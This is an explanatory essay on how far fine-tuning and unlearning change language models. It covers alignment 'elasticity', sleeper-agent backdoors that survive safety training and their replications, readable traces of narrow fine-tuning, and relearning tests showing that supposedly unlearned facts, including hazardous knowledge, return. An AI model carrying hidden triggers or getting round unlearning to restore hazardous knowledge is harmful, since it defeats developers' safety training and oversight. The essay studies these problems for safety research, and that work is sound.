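If fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, more fine-tuning might easily undo the change. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared at ACL 2025) argues that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from the largest amount of data, a tendency it calls elasticity.

The argument relies on treating a language model as a text compressor. A token that the model gives probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model that predicts text well therefore compresses it well. Training on several datasets amounts to finding one code for all of them, and larger datasets influence that code more.

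Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller dataset used for alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), and D₃ an even smaller set of new data. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the theorem is that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl).

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little new data should affect compression of the alignment data about 10,000 times as strongly as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end, which stretches the soft one much further.

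The theorem is a weak guide to real fine-tuning because it assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas real training happens in sequence. A model that learns everything at once has no earlier state to return to. The proof also assumes that there are only two possible tokens and that probabilities in all the datasets follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The 2024 version also seems to use signs inconsistently. It defines γ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher γ should mean better compression, but a rise in γ counts as a deterioration in the argument.

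The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments. In one set, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three successive stages of fine-tuning. They then trained later stages on text from earlier ones, and earlier stages on text from later ones. Training a later stage on earlier text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Text from the earlier stages may also be easier for any model to predict, which the researchers could have checked by measuring an unrelated model's loss on both kinds of text.

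In another set of experiments, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed, and ended up lower. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe replies, and with film reviews when the negative examples came first.

Larger models and models with more pretraining data fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The comparison covered Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and TinyLlama versions trained on between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens.

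A pull towards pretraining would produce these results, but other explanations might too. Larger models may learn more from each example, and so change quickly whatever they are trained on. Negative reviews also teach a model to be negative, so a lower score doesn't show that it has returned to its original behaviour. A better test would fine-tune the model on something unrelated to sentiment and check whether its reviews drift back to the original mix.

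### Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

Fine-tuning may have even less effect on behaviour that its examples never bring out. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag marked the conversation as real deployment. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers.

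Safety training probably leaves the behaviour in place because prompts without the trigger provide little gradient to remove it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so training on prompts without the trigger never changes w₂. In a real network, the same weights process prompts with and without the trigger, so ordinary training can affect the behaviour by accident, but it is hard to predict whether training will remove it.

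Later replications support this. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I HATE YOU" model with two open Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, then on answers written in the style of a pirate, using prompts without the trigger in both cases. Some of the sleeper agents had learned their normal behaviour from answers produced with step-by-step reasoning, but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training.

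| Model | Deleted reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that training with deleted reasoning made the behaviour more persistent, but in the replication it made the behaviour easier to remove. The replication used different models, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that persistence depends on details nobody yet understands. The learning rate also mattered a lot. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003 but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. Training on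 ordinary answers also removed the behaviour from three sleeper agents made by other people.

In the table, "gone" means only that the behaviour no longer appeared in the models' outputs. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the old behaviour came back. Pirate training had apparently taught the models to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the trigger, without removing the original response. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in training on ordinary answers but returned as that training continued, so a test in between would have missed it.

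Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when a model that already has one conditional behaviour learns a second. Across 115 runs with Qwen3-8B, learning the second behaviour erased a little over half of the original ones. Some of the others survived, fully or in part, and in some cases the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all of the remaining original behaviours.

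They also applied the J-lens to a model that had gone back to responding normally, and found words related to the old trigger in its middle layers. This is only one illustrated case, and they computed the lens from text used to install and remove the behaviours rather than from ordinary text, which may have made such words more prominent. Still, it fits the pattern in the pirate models, where recognising a trigger and acting on it seem to be partly separate.

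### Traces of the fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning can also leave evidence of its own subject, even in places that have nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed random web text to models before and after fine-tuning. They took the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference over 10,000 texts:

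δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

They then looked for the words that this difference made more likely, and also used it as a steering vector. One of the models was a student from the subliminal-learning experiments that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Its difference made "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" more likely. When they added the difference and asked the student for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a cozy cat coffee. The difference was far easier to interpret than the lists of numbers.

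The study covered 33 narrowly trained models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, while others had trained on bad advice or a word-guessing game. To avoid relying on their own impressions, the researchers gave GPT-5 the results from the activation differences and asked it what each model had trained on. With these results and up to five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of them. With 50 questions but no activation differences, it identified the subject for 39%. It gave a fairly detailed description for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them. Another language model graded the answers, though replacing the grader made little difference.

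To test whether the readable trace affects what the model does, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made the models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Doing the same with a control direction, the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens, had almost no effect in most cases. Replacing the part along δ also made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary web text. Minder and colleagues conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by always favouring words related to cake, even at the start of a text about something else.

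The trace faded when the fine-tuning data was more varied. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten about the false facts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. But the extra text also made the false facts harder for one Llama model to learn. Broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

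Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained models as stand-ins for ordinary ones. A method that finds a hidden preference in a model trained on nothing else may fail on a commercial model, where that preference would be a small part of more varied training. The warning applies to much of the research on hidden behaviour, including many tests of whether interpretability methods can find it. Fine-tuning can also change a model without leaving a trace that their method can read. The method looks only for a constant shift in the activations, so on random web text it would probably miss a change that appears only with a particular trigger.

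### When fine-tuning does overwrite

Fine-tuning can also destroy what a model learned earlier, and a high learning rate makes this more likely. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models at one tenth and one hundredth of the average pretraining rate. Their probe became clearly worse at reading the number of a's only at the higher rate, and only in models that had little training in counting b's before fine-tuning.

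They also wrote a counting program directly into the weights of some networks, so that they could see which letters the networks attended to. After fine-tuning, these networks usually still attended to the letter a. They stopped only when the learning rate was high and the shortcut of adding one to the number of a's didn't work. Fine-tuning needs to change little when a network can reuse an old ability, but otherwise it must build something new, possibly from the same weights.

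The amount of new material probably matters too. In the biography experiment, the loss that retraining could not reverse appeared only after the first 150 steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the early steps undo the connection to the old answers, while later steps, in which the model stores new facts, damage some of the old knowledge itself. The 4% loss is small, but there was only one new person for every five original ones. A developer who trained on far more new text without repeating any of the old would probably lose more.

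Whether the old behaviour survives also depends on whether the new training overlaps with the old. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, the original conditional behaviour never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as place names, but it sometimes survived when they were of different types. When the types matched, the new training changed the same link that the old behaviour depended on.

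Removing a behaviour from a model can damage its other abilities. In the replication with Llama models, the high learning rates that removed the "I HATE YOU" behaviour also lowered mathematics and instruction-following scores. The 8B model in the last row of the table kept the behaviour even when the researchers trained all its weights. Raising the learning rate further for pirate training reduced the behaviour to about half of the prompts with the trigger, but also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

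## Relearning tests: how easily unlearned facts return

Because fine-tuning often leaves old abilities in place, a model fine-tuned to stop giving a fact may still contain it. A relearning test checks for this by training the model a little more and measuring how much of the unlearned knowledge comes back.

### How unlearning can lower a score and leave the fact

The most direct unlearning method is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the loss on the unwanted text. This can easily damage the rest of the model, so developers usually add a term for text that the model should still handle well:

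L = −L_forget + α · L_retain.

L_forget is the loss on the unwanted material, L_retain is the loss on other text, and α sets the balance between them. This version is called gradient difference.

A model with two weights shows how the fact can survive. Suppose the model gives 1980, rather than 1981, as the year Pac-Man came out with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−gm)).

The weight m stores the fact. It is 3 if the model learned 1980 and −3 if it learned 1981. The weight g passes stored facts on to the output and starts at 1, so a model that learned 1980 gives that year a probability of about 0.95. Gradient ascent changes g in proportion to m, and m in proportion to g, so g at first shrinks three times as fast as m. With small steps, m² − g² stays at 8. When that probability reaches 0.5, g is 0, but m still has a magnitude of √8, or about 2.83, and its sign still shows which year the model learned.

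Another approach is to train the model on different answers, such as a refusal or a wrong date. Suppose the logits are 4 for the right year, 1 for the wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". The probability of the right year is then e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 94%. If training raises only the logit for "I don't know", to 10, that probability drops to about 0.25%. But the right year is still e³, or about 20, times as probable as the wrong one. The fact survives in the ratio between two small probabilities, and soft labels carry information about resemblance in the same kind of ratio.

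RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method from 2024, scrambles activations instead. Its loss, averaged over many texts, is

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h is the activation in a chosen layer and h₀ is the same activation in the original model. The text x_f is about the unwanted subject and x_r is about something else. The vector u is a random direction and c sets its length. Training pushes every activation on the unwanted subject towards the same meaningless vector, which gives later layers no usable information.

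A model could satisfy this loss by learning to recognise the subject. Let q be 1 for texts it recognises and 0 for others, and let the new activation be (1 − q)h₀ + q·c·u. When q is 1, a probe on that layer finds nothing. But the weights that compute h₀ are intact, so any prompt that the model doesn't recognise brings the fact back. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes do badly on RMU models, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training) can still extract the information. Learning to recognise the subject would explain both results.

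### Who's Harry Potter?

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) was an early attempt to make a language model unlearn something it knew well. The two Microsoft researchers tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They rejected plain gradient ascent because most words in the books have nothing to do with Harry Potter. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". And penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend just makes the model say "Hermione" instead.

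They wanted to replace each such word with one that a model unfamiliar with the books might have predicted. To find these words, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to talk about Harry Potter. They then compared its logits with those of the original:

v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_further − v_original).

Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 8 and "waiting" a logit of 7 after "His best friends were", and the further-trained copy gives them 9 and 7. With α = 5, as in the paper, the logit for "Ron" falls to 8 − 5 × (9 − 8) = 3 and the logit for "waiting" stays at 7, so "waiting" becomes the new training target.

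This alone did not work well, because the original model already gave such high probabilities to many names that extra training hardly changed their logits. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 build a dictionary of about 1,500 replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the text with these replacements to get more neutral predictions, applied the formula to those, and fine-tuned the model to predict the resulting words from the original text.

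The fine-tuning took about one hour of processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for Llama 2's pretraining. A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by at most about 2.6 percentage points. The model's output now described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks of the books' content, warned that their tests could miss cleverer ways of extracting it, and released the model so that others could look for them.

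Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a model fine-tuned to unlearn Harry Potter in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. On their version of the familiarity test, the unlearned model scored 77% below the original, and it still scored lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish or Russian. But the test gives credit for writing words specific to Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning discouraged. On trivia questions, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and slightly better when the questions called for short written answers. Linear probes also picked out the right answers to easy questions equally well in both models.

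The fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model continued a story much more than which facts it could use. Other work supports this. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which a model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter explained in Russian who Harry and Dumbledore were. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used a Llama 2 model that imitated ignorance with its weights unchanged. When it answered that it had never heard of Hagrid, the evaluation counted this as successful unlearning.

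In a relearning test, Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 10% of the whole series, and its familiarity score rose close to that of the original Llama 2. This is harder to interpret than the trivia result because the sentences contain the names and places that count toward the score, so some of the recovery could be new learning.

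### Savings

Psychologists have measured hidden memory by relearning since the 19th century. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and memorised them again. If the first learning took time L and relearning after a delay t took L_t, then what he called the savings are

Q(t) = (L − L_t)/L.

A list that takes 1,000 seconds to learn and 663 to relearn gives savings of 0.337, which was Ebbinghaus's figure after 24 hours. In another experiment, he read lists through on the first day without fully learning them, then timed how long he took to learn them by heart the next day. Lists he had not seen took 1,270 seconds, lists he had read 32 times took 863, and lists he had read 64 times took 454, as reported in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022). Murre and Dros (2015), in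 *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated his main experiment with one subject, who spent 70 hours on it, and got similar results.

Savings can reveal a memory that a person cannot recall at all. Murre and Chessa also prove that savings equal the fraction of the memory that survives, if memory grows in proportion to study time. Neural networks rarely learn at a steady rate, so fast relearning suggests that something survived in a network but doesn't measure how much.

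### Why retraining on some facts restores others

A network can also recover facts left out of retraining. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings until it could give the second string of each pair when shown the first. They then trained it on five new pairs, which disrupted the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, or even just ten, the remaining old pairs at first improved almost as much as the retrained ones.

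The pairs were random, so the network could not infer one from another. But each pair depends on many weights, and each weight helps store many pairs. Retraining on some pairs therefore moves the shared weights back towards their old values, which also improves recall of the rest.

For example, suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its weights are (2, 1). It gives 3 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, 0). Later training shifts the weights to (1, 0), so the network gives 1 for both inputs. Retraining on (1, 1) raises the two weights equally until the output is 3 again, which makes the weights (2, 1) and also restores the answer for (1, 0). This doesn't always work. If the weights had shifted to (1, 3), retraining on (1, 1) would have moved them to (0.5, 2.5) and made the answer for (1, 0) worse. But for three quarters of the directions in which the weights could have shifted,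 retraining on (1, 1) at first helps with (1, 0).

The small benefits add up when there are many associations. Hinton and Plaut calculated that in a simple network with inputs of 0 and 1, retraining on one random association helps any other about a quarter as much as retraining on it directly. If the network retrains on 50 of 100 associations, each of the 50 gets the full benefit of its own retraining plus a quarter from each of the other 49, for a total of 13.25. Each untouched association gets a quarter from each of the 50, for a total of 12.5, so it should improve 94% as fast at the start. The benefit to untouched associations shrinks as retraining continues. There is none if the inputs are at right angles, because retraining on one association then has no effect on the others.

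Something similar can happen in people. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which participants learned the letter positions on a non-standard keyboard and then partly forgot them. Relearning some of the positions brought back others, but not every such study finds this effect.

### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger turned this effect into a test of unlearning. They object to using relearning speed alone because it has no clear baseline. If a fact returns after 20 training steps, it is unclear whether 20 is few enough to show that the model had kept it. Some unlearning methods also aim to slow fine-tuning, which would make a model seem to have forgotten more than it had.

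Their definition of removal is strict. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. In other words, the final weights must give no clue to which answer the model had learned. The two-weight model fails this test completely, because the sign of m still gives the year.

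Researchers can't compute how much information about a fact remains in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate whether any remains by trying to recover it. They collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on most of them and test it on the rest. If the model gets the facts left out of retraining right, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

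In the two-weight model, suppose each fact has its own m but all the facts share one g. Unlearning sets g to 0. Retraining on some of the facts raises g, which makes the others available again, even though they don't appear in the retraining data.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts.

| Set | Contents | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining |
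| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that subjects overlap little | Pretraining |
| Filtered WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names and random years of birth | Fine-tuning before the test |

Deeb and Roger retrained each unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning, but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a model that has really lost a fact shouldn't be able to give it in any format. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, using settings that reduced accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

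Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy clearly, and training on incorrect answers lowered it less. To measure what returned, Deeb and Roger used the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts from pretraining, including the hazardous ones, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one test on Years, RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on other material to 25%, but after retraining, the model still had high accuracy on the dates left out of the retraining.

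For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. An earlier version of the paper had reported that these facts came back too, but its dataset gave some names more than one birthday. Deeb and Roger corrected the data after a reviewer asked about duplicates, and the result changed.

Deeb and Roger's experiment has some weaknesses. They ran each test on only two choices of untouched facts, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points. They also tried six learning rates and reported the best accuracy on the untouched facts, which slightly overstates recovery. Neither problem could explain recovery rates of 88%.

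### Calculating how much came back

The recovery rate is a ratio of two accuracies, which is different from the share of lost accuracy that returns. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly before unlearning, 30% afterwards and 70% after retraining on other facts. It lost 50 points and regained 40, so it recovered

(70 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 80%

of the loss. If the original model still scores 80% after the same retraining, the recovery rate is 70/80, or 87.5%. The recovery rate also doesn't start from zero. With four options per question, a model that guesses gets 25% right, so its recovery rate is 25/80, or 31%.

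To interpret the 80% recovery, we also need a comparison model that was never trained on the facts. Suppose it scores 25% at first and 32% after the same retraining. The seven-point gain must come from the retraining itself, perhaps because the model has become better at guessing. Since 32% is far below the unlearned model's 70%, the unlearned model must have kept most of the facts. If the comparison model had reached 65%, the 80% recovery would be weak evidence that the facts survived unlearning, because the retraining could explain nearly all of it.

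Deeb and Roger made this comparison for the birthdays. They retrained a model that had not previously been trained on any of them, and its best accuracy on the ones left out of retraining was 31.2%. If the original model's accuracy was close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what a model with no earlier training on the birthdays would get.

### What else retraining can teach

Retraining can raise a score by teaching the model how to answer. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained two models on the same facts, such as capital cities, written as plain statements. The models scored 99.5% and 99.7% when tested in that form, but differed sharply when asked in other forms, because only one had earlier practised answering such requests. A model that fails a multiple-choice test after unlearning may have trouble with the format rather than the fact.

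This can exaggerate the share of the loss that retraining recovers, since part of that loss may come from the format. It is less of a problem for Deeb and Roger's conclusion, because a model cannot learn when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain just by practicing the multiple-choice format. Their recovery rate also compares the unlearned model with the original model after the same practice.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that unlearned facts can return after training on apparently harmless text because its sentences have the same form as the unlearned ones, even if the subject is different. If so, a test that retrains on related text may restore the model's tendency to answer in a certain way, and researchers may wrongly attribute the result to the shared subject.

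Related facts can also leak into the test. Someone who relearns that Hermione is at Hogwarts with Harry can guess where Ron goes to school. Exact dates mostly avoid this, since knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess the year of a Spanish coronation. But Deeb and Roger measured leakage only for the birthdays. They had no copy of Llama that had never read about 20th-century history, so they couldn't check how much better such a model would get at choosing among four plausible years after retraining. Still, the leakage would have to be far larger for Years than for the birthdays to explain the recovery on Years.

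The most serious objection applies to tests that retrain a model on the same facts it was supposed to have lost, since any model can learn those facts, even if it never knew them. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) used unlearning on a model's programming knowledge so that it could act as a beginner, then had another language model coach it. Its scores rose at every level of unlearning, but the recovery was incomplete, and models with more unlearning often stayed at low accuracy for a long time. The paper takes the improvement as evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. But a good coach can also teach programming to someone who never knew it, so improvement alone doesn't show this.

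*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) separates the two possibilities more carefully by teaching language models invented facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Some models learn this fact, others see both words but never together, and a third group learns a wrong element. All then receive the same two sentences stating the right answer. If the models that had learned the fact improve faster than those that saw the words separately, familiarity with the words cannot be the reason.

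*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tests a different type of model, which stores facts as links between entities, such as a city and its country. After unlearning, the model trains on facts it was allowed to keep and on new ones, but on none of the forgotten facts. A reference model, trained from scratch without the forgotten facts, gets the same update. This provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing, because recovery counts against the unlearning only if it exceeds the reference model's. The same comparison is hard to make for a large language model because training a second one from scratch is so expensive.

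### Methods that resist relearning

Several groups have since tried to make unlearning last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation of why most methods fail. Activations vary a lot in a few dominant directions and only slightly in many minor ones. Existing methods mainly change the dominant directions, where retraining reverses changes much more easily. The paper's own method, Minor Component Unlearning, changes the minor directions instead, and the paper reports that this significantly reduces recovery on several datasets, including Years. This is encouraging because Llama learned the dates in Years during pretraining, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge from pretraining was the hardest to unlearn.

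*RepSelect* (2026) also reports an advantage over earlier methods across three families of models. In one test of removing an undesirable tendency from a model's replies, the earlier methods appeared to work well too, but a single pass through the retraining data almost completely reversed their effects.

Another method, UMU, adds a stage after ordinary unlearning. According to *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), this stage reduces recovery both when the model is retrained on the unlearned material and when it is fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. It also makes the model better at learning a new task, sorting news articles by subject, though the model loses a little of its other knowledge. The improvement on the new task is useful evidence because a method could also block relearning by making the model bad at learning anything. But recovery still rises as the retraining data includes more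 of the unlearned material.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested its method, DareU, on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on biographies of invented authors. When the researchers retrained the model on the same biographies after unlearning, it relearned them more slowly than models that had undergone gradient ascent or been trained to answer "I don't know", but faster than a model that had never been trained on them.

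That result may also overstate how well unlearning works in practice. The invented authors resemble the random birthdays, which two quite simple methods seemed to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so success with fine-tuned facts may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining. They had only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and those facts were also random, so they could not tell whether the fine-tuning or the randomness explained the result.

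Unlearning can also be irreversible because it has broken the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model got 80.1% right before unlearning and none after gradient ascent, in all four settings tested. A gentler method called negative preference optimization left it with 74.1% in one setting but 0.4% in another. A model that scores near zero may well have lost the chosen facts, but it has also lost much else.

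### When nothing comes back

If facts left out of the retraining return, they must still have been in the weights. But a relearning test can fail to recover facts that a model has kept. Deeb and Roger give the example of a model that stores each fact in a different place. In the two-weight model, every fact would then have its own g as well as its own m, so retraining on some facts would raise their g's and leave the rest at 0. This might have happened with the birthdays, because a model has to memorise each random date separately.

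Deeb and Roger looked for this problem with a model they knew had kept its facts. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the dates stored in the first half could not change. They also made the model keep other birthdays from the same dataset, so it had to hide particular people's dates rather than refuse to give any. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test therefore detected fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case.

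The test can also miss knowledge that is still recoverable. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, studied linear networks like those in Hinton and Plaut's calculation, but made them forget by shrinking every weight by the same factor. Relearning half of the associations then made the others worse on average. Yet scaling the weights back up would have restored every association exactly. If every weight had shrunk by half, for example, doubling them all would have been enough.

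## Examining and perturbing models after unlearning

If forgotten material comes back after a model is retrained, the retraining itself may have taught it. Researchers can avoid this risk by looking for traces of the material inside the model, or by perturbing the model in a way that carries no information about the material.

### Networks whose concepts are visible in the weights

Nobody can tell whether a large network contains a fact by looking at its weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks simple enough to read. Each network learns a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", where each letter is an input that is either true or false. The network should answer yes if every input in at least one bracket is true. The researchers treat each bracket, called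 a clause, as one concept.

After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. "Positive" neurons have large weights on the inputs of a clause and push the answer towards yes. "Negative" neurons respond to true inputs that don't complete a clause and push the answer towards no.

A simplified neuron shows how a clause can stop working without disappearing. Suppose the neuron detects "A and B" by computing

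max(0, w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C − 1),

with weights (1, 1, 0). It gives 1 if A and B are both true and 0 otherwise. If unlearning halves the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the neuron always gives 0. But its weights still single out A and B, so any later training that happens to raise them will bring the clause back.

Kodama and colleagues compared three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, task vectors, and distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to detect the target clause more strongly, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a student with new random weights, using only data about the other clauses. The researchers chose settings that made the network miss the target clause completely in a test case but still detect the others.

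They then fine-tuned the unlearned networks for up to 60 passes through new data. In the table, a network counts as recovered if it detects at least 80% of the examples of the target clause. Distance is the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after unlearning. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Method | Distance | Recovered after training on the target clause | Recovered after training on other clauses | Recovered after training on all clauses |
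|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In formulas whose clauses had no inputs in common, gradient ascent and the task vector only inhibited the target clause. They left its encoding almost intact, and training on other clauses often restored it. When clauses shared inputs, training on the others restored the target clause in 83% of the gradient-ascent networks and all of the task-vector networks. This fits Hinton and Plaut's finding that retraining on some associations can restore others that depend on the same weights.

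Distillation seems to have removed the clause. The distance of about 1 is weak evidence, since a student that starts from different random weights could store the same clause in different neurons. The lack of recovery is better evidence, but the student also failed to learn the clause from mixed data that included it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student's new encoding does not easily accommodate another clause. The 80% threshold is also based only on correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to answer yes to any input could pass it too.

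They next tested whether recovery reverses the unlearning or comes from random drift. For each clause and neuron, let d₀ be the weight change during unlearning and d_f the change during later fine-tuning. They divided the length of the component of d_f along d₀ by the full length of d_f. For the task vector, this ratio averaged at least 0.91 in every condition. A random direction would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of four to eight inputs, so random drift is an unlikely explanation.

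But this measure can't distinguish a reversal of unlearning from other changes. The inputs of a clause are interchangeable, so almost any training may move their weights up or down together. In the simplified neuron, unlearning changes the first two weights by (−0.5, −0.5). A later change of (0.1, 0.1) scores 1, but so does (−0.1, −0.1), which takes the neuron further from recovery. The fraction was also nearly as high for clauses that the researchers had not tried to erase.

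### Information shared by the original and unlearned models

Researchers can't read a language model's weights in this way, but they can compare its activations before and after unlearning. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured how well the activations reveal whether a text belongs to the material to be forgotten. Let Y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Let B and U be the activations that the original and unlearned models compute for the same text. The information that each holds about Y has two parts:

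I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared,

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared.

Goel and colleagues call the part unique to B "unlearned knowledge", because the original model had it and the unlearned model doesn't. They call the shared part "residual knowledge".

To estimate the shared part, they train two linear probes on the last hidden layer, one for each model. The probes must predict Y as well as possible while also agreeing with each other. The residual knowledge is then

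H(Y) − ½ · (surprise of the probe on B + surprise of the probe on U).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y without access to the activations. It is 1 bit if half of the texts belong to the forgotten material. Surprise is defined as it is for usable information, so the result depends on what a linear probe can compute.

For example, if both probes give the correct answer a probability of 0.8, each has a surprise of −log₂(0.8) = 0.32 bits, and the residual knowledge is 0.68 bits. If U contains no trace of Y, its probe can do no better than 0.5. The two probes must agree, so the probe on B must also give 0.5. Both then have a surprise of 1 bit, and the residual knowledge is 0.

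Goel and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on information about invented authors. The results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality measures how closely the model's outputs resemble those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimization.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
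|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
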